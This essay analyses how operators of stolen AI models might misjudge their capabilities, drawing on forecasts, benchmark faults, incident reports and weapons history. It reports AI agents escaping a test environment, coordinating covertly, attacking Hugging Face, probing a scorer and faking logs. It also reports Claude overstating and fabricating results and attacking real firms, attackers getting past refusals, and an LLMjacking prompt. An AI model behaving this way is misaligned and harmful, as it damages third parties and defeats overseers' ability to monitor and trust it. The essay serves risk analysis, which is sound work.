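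The error looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentages. A reader noted in a comment under the report that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast implied about two. Before that, four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what time horizon AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. For the median forecast to be right, the best result could rise by only another 18 minutes in the more than seven months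 left in the year.

These examples may overstate how common underestimation is. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as a model exceeds it, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030, so early checks will mostly find forecasts that were too cautious. This is less of a problem for the 2022 tournament, because the institute assessed 38 questions with known outcomes, and the forecasts for some of them were too optimistic.

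### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In biology, experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most didn't expect it until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already matched the best team by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, about twice the experts' average on questions in their own specialities.

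The experts had treated this result as a serious warning sign. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the best team. Some months after o3's result, the institute surveyed a different panel, and the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition of the outbreak. The two panels aren't strictly comparable, but it seems that a score can look more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has reached it.

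That later panel of 77 people also predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted three core tasks in making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts of the share who would complete all three:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
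| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit from AI, but large enough to contradict the 27% forecast. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%.

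The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but mostly because they overrated the novices. They expected nearly a third of the novices to succeed without AI, and expected AI to raise that rate by a third. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the groups could also be due to chance.

The first panel expected the score later than it came, and the second, on average, overestimated practical success. An operator who ran the virology test on a stolen model would know its score but might still overestimate the practical success that would follow from it.

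### The same weights with different scores

Open-weight models allow a more direct check, because outsiders can test the same weights as the developer. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores with its results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch AI measured 67%. Epoch AI could have missed a difference of about six points, but it found no sign of a large error in either direction. An outsider who sets up a simple test competently can apparently get close to the developer's result.

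A poor set-up can produce a much larger error even on the same kind of test. Epoch AI tested another open-weight model, GLM-4.6, through 15 companies that host it for customers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the model scored about 80% with two hosts and below 40% with two others. An outsider who used one of the worst hosts would have underestimated the model by about 40 points. The causes included truncated answers, lower token limits than the hosts advertised and settings that were never passed to the model.

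In another case, a host later found and corrected the fault. Microsoft's Azure service scored 80% in a comparison of companies running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A Microsoft employee, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, explained that an outdated version of vLLM, a program for running language models, had ignored customers' choice of reasoning effort and set every request to medium. The first estimate was too low, and would have stayed too low if nobody had compared Azure with other hosts.

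Both cases concern getting a model to run properly, which every thief would have to do. They provide little evidence of how far outsiders underestimate a model's best performance on difficult tasks, because neither involved a second team working harder to elicit it. Epoch AI warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that every stage can introduce mistakes. A thief with a released model could find a large fault by comparing results with the published scores, but a thief with an unreleased model might accept a score of 40% as accurate when a fault had lowered it.

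Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's capability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public benchmarks understated open models' lag behind closed models by almost a factor of two. According to the analysis, faulty hosting may have lowered the open models' private scores, in which case the public benchmarks understated the lag by less.

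### Forecasts that looked too fast

Some close observers have expected AI to advance faster than it did, or at least thought for a time that they had. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from around 25% to about 15%. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave a substantial chance that AI would outperform the best human programmers by 2027. Within weeks, Lifland revised the model in response to feedback and moved the expected date later.

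Both groups have since been surprised in the other direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, and then Opus 4.6, were better than the author had expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland and a colleague reported that AI agents' programming had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They cut their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* moved the expected dates slightly earlier again.

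These forecasts haven't come due yet, so the revisions are changes of opinion, not proven errors. Still, the revisions make it hard to claim that experts always underestimate AI. People who follow the subject full time changed direction within a year, largely because of what a few new models could do.

### What direct testing would correct

Most of these forecasting errors were about models that didn't exist yet or that the forecasters hadn't tested. The operator of a stolen model could run a virology test instead of predicting the score. The experts' low forecasts are therefore little reason to expect an operator to underrate a model on tasks that are easy to test. They are better evidence of how people judge a model's worth from its general reputation, as an official who must approve the budget for testing it might.

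Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. An operator could also apply that rule by plotting the public scores of the model's predecessors, extending the line and checking whether the stolen model falls far below it. A large shortfall would be a reason to look for a fault like those at GLM-4.6's hosts before concluding that the model is weak. The rule would help less with abilities that nobody has measured for long, and in the tournament it benefited from many questions about things that change slowly.

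Few operators could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial in secret, so most would have to read the model's answers and guess, much as the forecasters did, how much they would help in the laboratory. The panel's overestimate is therefore more relevant here than other forecasters' low forecasts of test scores, although it comes from a single trial with models from 2025. Hiring a virologist might not improve the guess, since the virologists on the panel were no better than anyone else at predicting how beginners would do.

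A single disappointing result can also change expectations a great deal. After learning the trial's outcome, the panel predicted that only 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models. This may be right, but the panel had no results from those models at the time. An operator whose first laboratory attempt failed could become just as sceptical.

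## Reports of operators and developers surprised by their models

Attackers and AI developers can lose much more by misjudging a model than participants in the trials or forecasting surveys did. Since late 2025, several reports have described what happened when attackers and developers ran capable models against real or realistic targets. None of these cases is known to have involved stolen weights, but they are evidence of what the people in charge believed about a model and how they found out they were wrong.

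### An espionage campaign whose results needed checking

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude through Anthropic's own service. It built a scaffold around Claude Code, mostly from freely available security tools, and split each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. To get past Claude's refusals, its members claimed to work for legitimate security firms.

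Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an attack and carrying it out, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

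Anthropic inferred the 80% to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. The figure does not measure success, since any hours Claude wasted on a useless lead would have raised it. The number of intrusions is a better measure of success but is hard to interpret. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. A human team might have done better or worse against the same targets. Anthropic was also banning the group's accounts while it investigated, which may have stopped attacks that would have succeeded.

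Claude's reports to the attackers are more direct evidence of overestimation. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude also wrote the records that let one operator take over from another, so an unchecked false claim could have misled people who never saw the original output, or spoiled later steps in a long chain.

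Anthropic doesn't say what the attackers expected of Claude. The attackers required a person to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. They may have distrusted the model's judgement, or only wanted control over which organisations they attacked. The case is good evidence that a model's own reports can make it look more successful than it is, but weak evidence that a professional team would believe those reports. A less skilled group could still test a password by trying it, but might be unable to judge the model's claim that a stolen file is valuable.

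Anthropic was also partly surprised. Its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and it had predicted further growth. But in its announcement of the campaign, Anthropic says the speed at which the capabilities had developed at scale stood out.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Readers can use the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August to work out, at least roughly, what the company had already seen its models do.

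GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident, but an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale, so the research model's larger role was probably due more to its training than to its size.

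The first signs came in May, during training. Some agents had tasks they couldn't complete without files from the internet, and they began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to get online. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

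In late June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in the same server and gave themselves administrator rights. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the test, and they saw the agents using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI discovered the takeover the next day, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's maker, JFrog. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

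By then, people at OpenAI had evidence that its agents could find unknown flaws, take over an internal server, reach the internet and communicate without permission. But the leaders who handled incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

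### What the agents did when testing resumed

On 8 July the agents found another way to leave messages on the server. They then used a second unknown flaw to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Using the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they went from running code on one machine to having administrative control of several clusters in under 13 hours. The exposed credentials made the attack easier, so not all of its success is evidence of unusual skill.

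OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

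Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code that each task asked for. They didn't think this would be enough, because they expected the automatic scorer to check whether they had obtained the code in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as they know, the check the agents expected did not exist.

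OpenAI attributes the incident to unexpected coordination between agents, previously unknown flaws and indirect routes out of the test environment. Much of the surprise was therefore about behaviour and containment. OpenAI had already seen agents take over a server, but it had not expected hundreds of them to organise an attack on another company, and it had believed its barriers would hold.

It had also underestimated the agents' capability in at least one respect. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A test that scores each agent separately would miss this. The test environment's controls also reflected what OpenAI calls its "understanding of the threat at the time". The agents' escape showed that this understanding was out of date, though staff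 had seen much of the evidence beforehand.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence of its own agents' involvement until 20 July, while investigating an alert about something else the agents had done inside OpenAI. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

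### What a less informed operator would face

OpenAI's elicitation results did not prevent the attack. Its records of how the agents had behaved in training and earlier tests were more relevant, and might have helped if the right people had understood them in time. OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that this behaviour increased over one of the training runs behind the research model. A thief who took that model would get the tendency along with the weights, but not the training logs that reveal it.

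They would also lack much of what restrains the model in OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with OpenAI's production scaffold and system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's request. Neither is part of the weights, so someone who knew a model only as a customer might badly underestimate how often it would exceed its task without them.

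The 100-fold figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from one test and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. An operator might also restore some of the effect with a prompt telling the model which systems to leave alone, but they would first have to realise that the instruction was necessary.

Trying to measure the most a model can do can itself create risks. For its tests, OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. An operator who suspected they were underrating a stolen model would have good reason to run the same kind of test, probably with weaker barriers around it.

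The risk of coordination also depends on how many agents an operation runs. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents joined the board. At that rate, a group running 20 agents would expect about one to seek out others, and it would find few. The rate would vary with the model and the tasks, but large-scale coordination is a more realistic danger for a state programme or a rival company than for a small group. A small group could still have a single agent break out and attack a stranger's system.

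An operator may not be able to establish what happened by reading the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to make one command appear in the record as another, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful, small-scale fakes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. An operator whose only copy of the record was written where the agent could reach it would be in a worse position than OpenAI.

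### Tests that were connected to the internet

OpenAI's first public account of the incident, on 21 July, led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into a total of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April.

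The tests belonged to Irregular, an evaluation partner of Anthropic. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the machines were online, and neither company knew. Claude looked for a way to complete its exercise, found real systems and mistook them for part of the test.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

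- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database and obtained several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it didn't stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so that it was available. The model had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.
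- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

Claude's skill was not the surprise here, since it used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That reading suits the company, which was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published the account. But the facts mostly support the reading, because one false statement in the prompt and one open connection were enough to turn a test into an intrusion.

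An operator building a private test range could make the same mistake and have nobody to catch it. Two companies that do this work professionally missed it for about three months. Such incidents can also be very rare among ordinary runs. Six in 141,006 transcripts is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic found them quickly because it knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for.

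The Claude models in these tests had lost their external monitoring but kept their safety training, which may partly explain why the research model stopped. A thief who trained away a model's refusals might also weaken this restraint, though nobody tested that here. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### Attackers who did not check the model

On 21 October 2026 the security firm Symantec reported on an attack tool that looks for AI models whose owners have left them open to the internet. Symantec had set up a decoy, or honeypot, that posed as one of these models with no model behind it. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the attackers sent the decoy their entire working prompt, evidently expecting a model to carry it out.

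The prompt included about 74 tools and an elaborate attempt to overcome refusals. It told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, looking for new targets, stealing databases and credentials, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. The decoy recorded the prompt but did not run the attackers' tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Symantec's evidence therefore shows what the attackers wanted from a model, but little about how well the tool worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* adds that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers were behind the activity or how many victims they compromised.

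In LLMjacking, attackers gain only access to a model, and the weights stay on the owner's machine, though Symantec calls the model "stolen". The practice still gives some indication of how some criminals treat a capable system that someone else developed. They seem to care more about whether it responds than about how good it is.

Other cases fit this pattern. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes three operators who connected their tools to the company's decoys between March and May 2026. Two of them used ready-made frameworks for breaking into systems. In June, Sysdig (2026) observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) reports that criminals in an earlier operation did test hijacked access before reselling it at a 40% to 60% discount. A reseller needs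 to know that the access works, which is much simpler to test than what the model can do.

Some attackers find out which model they have reached. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) reports that scanners asked exposed systems how many states the United States has. Models handle the question differently, so the answer can help identify them. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* (2026) describes the same campaign as an attempt to map which models were reachable and how their owners had configured them. Attackers who know a model's name can look up its published scores, but they can't learn anything about its dangerous capabilities from the question about states.

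Skipping the tests may be sensible for these attackers. The victim pays for the computing, and researchers have counted roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. If one model is weak, the attackers can try another. They also don't need one chain of 100,000 steps to succeed, because the tool attacks many targets and failing at one may not affect the next. Someone running stolen frontier weights on their own hardware would pay for the computing behind every failure, and would have only one model to learn about.

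A prompt meant to work with any model is likely to leave much of a very strong model's capability unused. Symantec found that the tool used only familiar techniques, in a new combination. An operator who gave such a prompt to a stolen frontier model might find that it steals passwords quickly and reliably, and never learn that it could also find unknown flaws in a browser. But the operator would also be trusting an untested model to act for 100,000 steps without approval.

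The decoys may make attackers look more careless than they are. A careful attacker would have given the supposed model a small task first, noticed that something was wrong and left without revealing the prompt. Most of the more than 127,000 requests that Symantec's decoy received were reconnaissance, and some may have come from careful attackers. The attackers who sent the full prompt may also have tested it thoroughly where Symantec couldn't see.

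### Which cases come to light

All these reports depend on somebody noticing an incident and publishing it. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the sustained attack eventually triggered its detection systems, and it can see only what people do with Claude. A group that used Claude sparingly, or ran an open-weight model on its own machines, would not appear in Anthropic's records. The GTG-1002 report also omits technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that outsiders could compare with their own evidence.

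Companies also influence what investigators can examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly wider period, beginning on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the warning signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes.

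The investigators also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for fuller inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and investigate whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

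Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on the security firm's work for more than 625,000 organisations and finds that AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster. It describes the evidence of entirely new kinds of attack as "limited rather than absent". This broader sample is a useful check on a few famous cases, but a security firm sees the attack and not the plan behind it, so it can't tell whether the attacker hoped for more from the model or could have got more.

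An operator who overrates a model may launch an attack that fails, and the target may notice. If an operator underrates a model and puts it aside, there is nothing to report. Underestimation becomes visible mainly when the underrated model does something drastic, as at Hugging Face. Incident counts therefore can't show which error is more common, and they probably miss most cases of underestimation.

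A stolen model would be even harder to observe. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, and by 25 July OpenAI had shut down the research model and locked away its weights. The developer of a stolen model would have no such control over the stolen copy and no logs to search, so it would probably learn of an incident only if a victim noticed. Hugging Face noticed when hundreds of agents attacked it, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its own incidents had not detected them.

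## Earlier cases of stolen or copied weapons used without their makers' knowledge

There is no confirmed theft of a frontier AI model to study, but attackers and governments have worked with other dangerous technologies without the makers' accumulated knowledge, with very different results in three cases. Outsiders used a leaked American hacking tool within weeks, and at least one of their attacks probably spread further than they intended. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American atomic bomb and still needed four years to build one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a biological agent without knowing that it was harmless.

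### A leaked exploit and two outbreaks

EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, reportedly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 14 April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published it along with other NSA tools. Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018) notes that Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but computers without the patch remained vulnerable.

People at the NSA seem to have known how powerful the EternalBlue exploit was. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* repeats a former employee's warning that if a target used it against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". Outsiders had to form their own view, and on the day of the leak, *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported that security experts considered it the most damaging so far. Late that night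 Microsoft announced that it had patched the flaws, which presumably made the leak look much less serious. Four weeks later, on 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread across 150 countries.

Attackers had learned to use the leaked tools even before that. According to Check Point's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017), one of the tools had already infected more than 400,000 computers. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers EternalPulsar malware* reports that WannaCry and NotPetya, a second outbreak in June, used only some of the leaked exploits. This is weak evidence that the attackers underrated the rest, since they may have thought EternalBlue was enough.

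NotPetya began among companies that used M.E.Doc, financial software popular in Ukraine, and spread to large firms around the world. The shipping company Maersk said it had to spend up to $300 million replacing computers and servers (Fortune, 2018). The journalist Andy Greenberg called NotPetya a "$10 billion cyberattack" (quoted in InsideHook). His total is probably rougher than Maersk's figure, which would be about 3% of it. The leaked exploits can't have caused all of the damage, because Microsoft (2017) found that NotPetya tried them only when its other ways of spreading had failed.

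It is uncertain whether the attackers expected an outbreak on this scale. The security company ESET (2017) described NotPetya as one of a series of attacks in Ukraine, and ESET (2018) judged that it had hit large firms worldwide "most probably as unintended collateral damage". But Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at ESET, thought the attack showed "a deep understanding of the resources at their disposal". Both judgements could be right if the attackers knew their tools well but misjudged how far the victims' networks reached. Or they may have foreseen the spread and not cared. The White House, which blames Russia, called the attack reckless, according to Fortune. These are all outsiders' inferences, and ESET's judgement about collateral damage doesn't cover WannaCry.

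NotPetya is the closest parallel to an operator causing more damage than planned with a stolen model. It suggests that good test results for the tool itself might not be enough to prevent this. The attackers could hardly have learned from the NSA's records on EternalBlue which foreign companies had offices on a Ukrainian network.

An exploit is much easier to judge than a model because it does one thing, and an attacker can test whether it works on a practice machine. Scaffolding or extra computing time can extend what a model does, but neither would have given EternalBlue a new capability. Installing Microsoft's patch also closed the flaw that EternalBlue used. Defenders could patch any flaw that a stolen model found, but the operator could then use the model to look for another. The Shadow Brokers published their files, so defenders could study them, whereas the theft of a model could stay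 secret.

### Soviet and British copies of the American bomb

The nuclear record gives more support to the view that stolen knowledge is hard to use. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 paper, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge. If a diagram and a textbook were enough, they reasoned, any country that had them and the necessary nuclear material should be able to build a bomb without much trouble.

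The Soviet Union copied an American atomic bomb from an unusually good diagram. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed drawing and description of the bomb that the United States would soon test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, was already working on his own bomb but decided that a copy would be safer. The team tested the copy in 1949, having taken slightly longer than the Americans took to develop the original.

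Khariton later said that the espionage had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his team had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". Officials questioned why he needed 70 people to staff the design centre, but he ended up needing many times that number. The stolen material, together with a published American report, did give the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. A developer's record of failed set-ups could similarly give the operator of a stolen model the confidence to try fewer approaches.

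Khariton's team repeated the American work partly because it needed the practice and had to make the parts work with Soviet materials and equipment, not necessarily because it distrusted Fuchs. Missing skill was also not the only reason the work took four years. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. In their original paper, they say that the record combines the time needed to make the material with the time needed to design the weapon, so it cannot show how long either would take alone.

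The British case is in some ways a stricter test, because Britain had people as well as documents. More than 20 members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory. In 1944, British planners expected that a research establishment covering both reactors and weapons would need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the programme employed more than 5,000 people in non-industrial jobs, over 1,000 of them on weapons. It took five years to produce a bomb, and the design ended up differing from the American one. Some of the delay occurred because other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff.

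All this work seems to have been effective, because as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country after the United States succeeded in its first test. They accept that this counts against a strong version of their argument, in which nobody could master the design without learning from people who had done it. It is also evidence that people running a stolen model without its makers' experience can avoid overrating it, if they can spend years testing it.

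Even experts could be overconfident. Before Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the Los Alamos documents, but its first two tests in 1953 failed. Those failures reflect less badly on Livermore because it had deliberately tried something new instead of copying a design that worked.

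A lack of tacit knowledge usually delays a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. Dennis (*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*) concludes that a programme without such knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it. But Mackenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

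Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, and its scientists still had to build it. A thief with a model's weights already has the finished product, which is the most important difference between the two cases. Fuchs's diagram is more like a stolen copy of the developer's methods.

### Aum Shinrikyo's harmless attack

Aum Shinrikyo did far less checking than the Soviet bomb team. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) described the cult as the only group that had by then tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. It had impressive resources and dedicated staff, but its biological programme failed.

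In the early 1990s, members of the cult released what they believed was a deadly agent in Tokyo. OODA Loop's *Technical Hurdles Separate Terrorists From Biowarfare* reports that the material was harmless and that they did not know this. Frustrated by the failure, the cult turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 it killed 12 people in Tokyo. The group was still dangerous despite overrating its biological work, because it had the money and the will to try something else.

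Lack of scientific knowledge was only part of the problem. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a biological weapons programme needs more than the right information and experts, because its success also depends on its social environment and on how it organises and manages its work. Secrecy makes success harder because members of a covert programme cannot share what they know as freely. Her later book adds that Aum's leaders interfered in the scientific work and punished failure harshly, which led staff to report false results.

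A group organised like this could easily overrate a stolen model. A member who finds that the model's advice doesn't work may be safest saying that it does. The leaders would then have two unreliable sources, the model and their own staff. Fear can't be the whole explanation, since Khariton's team worked for Stalin and presumably had much to fear too. But the team also had skilled scientists, a whole country's resources and a planned test explosion that would have exposed any false report.

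Aum is a single case, and its members left no systematic record of how confident they were before the release. They may have had doubts and gone ahead anyway. They also had no developer's test results to steal and no expert system to consult about their plan. A group with a frontier model might at least receive a warning to check its material first.

### A model that can help with its own testing

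A stolen model works as soon as the operator has installed it on suitable hardware. The Soviet and British teams had to build a nuclear industry before they could test a complete weapon, while an operator could run hundreds of software tests in the first week. Most early failures would waste only computing time.

Dennis gives the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, as an example of practical skill becoming part of a machine. At first the method worked only in laboratories that had a technician with a special gift for it. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into equipment, and users now need only training on their own machine. A trained model may be more like this equipment than like Fuchs's diagram. But equipment was not enough for Iraq's nuclear programme, which had ample computing power, weapons-related software and many specialised machines, and still had not succeeded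 by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy. The Soviet team had much of this knowledge but lacked the practical skill. A thief who takes only a model's weights lacks both, but much of the explicit knowledge consists of prompts, settings and code, which the model could help to recreate.

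For example, the operator could ask the model to write a scaffold, suggest 50 versions of a prompt and run each on the same task. The model could then read the transcripts of failed runs and look for a missing tool or an unclear instruction. A capable model might notice an omission like the one in Naptime's prompt without human help. That could shorten the search from months to days, although this is a guess based on what models do in other software work.

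The model's explanations may be wrong, and checking them with the same model helps less than it seems to. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of its 100 answers are right. When asked to review them, it approves 72 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, because it often repeats its mistakes. About 86% of the approved answers are right, up from 80% before the review. If an independent expert approved the same 72 right answers but only two wrong ones, about 97% of the approved answers would be right. A small group with one model and no expert has to rely on the weaker check. If the model also writes the test questions, it may leave out the subjects it is weakest in.

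In software, the operator can test the model's explanations, so they don't have to be reliable as long as the tests are. If the model's explanation for a failure is a missing debugger, the operator can add one and see whether the success rate rises. The operator can also test the model's predictions of its own success.

In biology, the check is usually another experiment. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not remove the barrier to biological weapons, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Her view predates today's models, but the main result of the laboratory trial with 2025 models is consistent with it. Elicitation is an example of this new expertise. If Aum's members had asked a model whether their material was dangerous, they might have received advice to have it tested or a false assurance that it was ready.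 To know which answer to believe, they would have needed a sound test and people willing to report the result.

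## What each error means for proliferation risk

An operator's mistake about a stolen model endangers other people only if it changes what the operator does. Someone who puts the chance of breaking into a bank at 60% when it is 90% would probably attack either way. A mistake matters more when it leads the operator to try an attack that has almost no chance of working, or to give up on one that could well succeed.

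### When a wrong belief changes a decision

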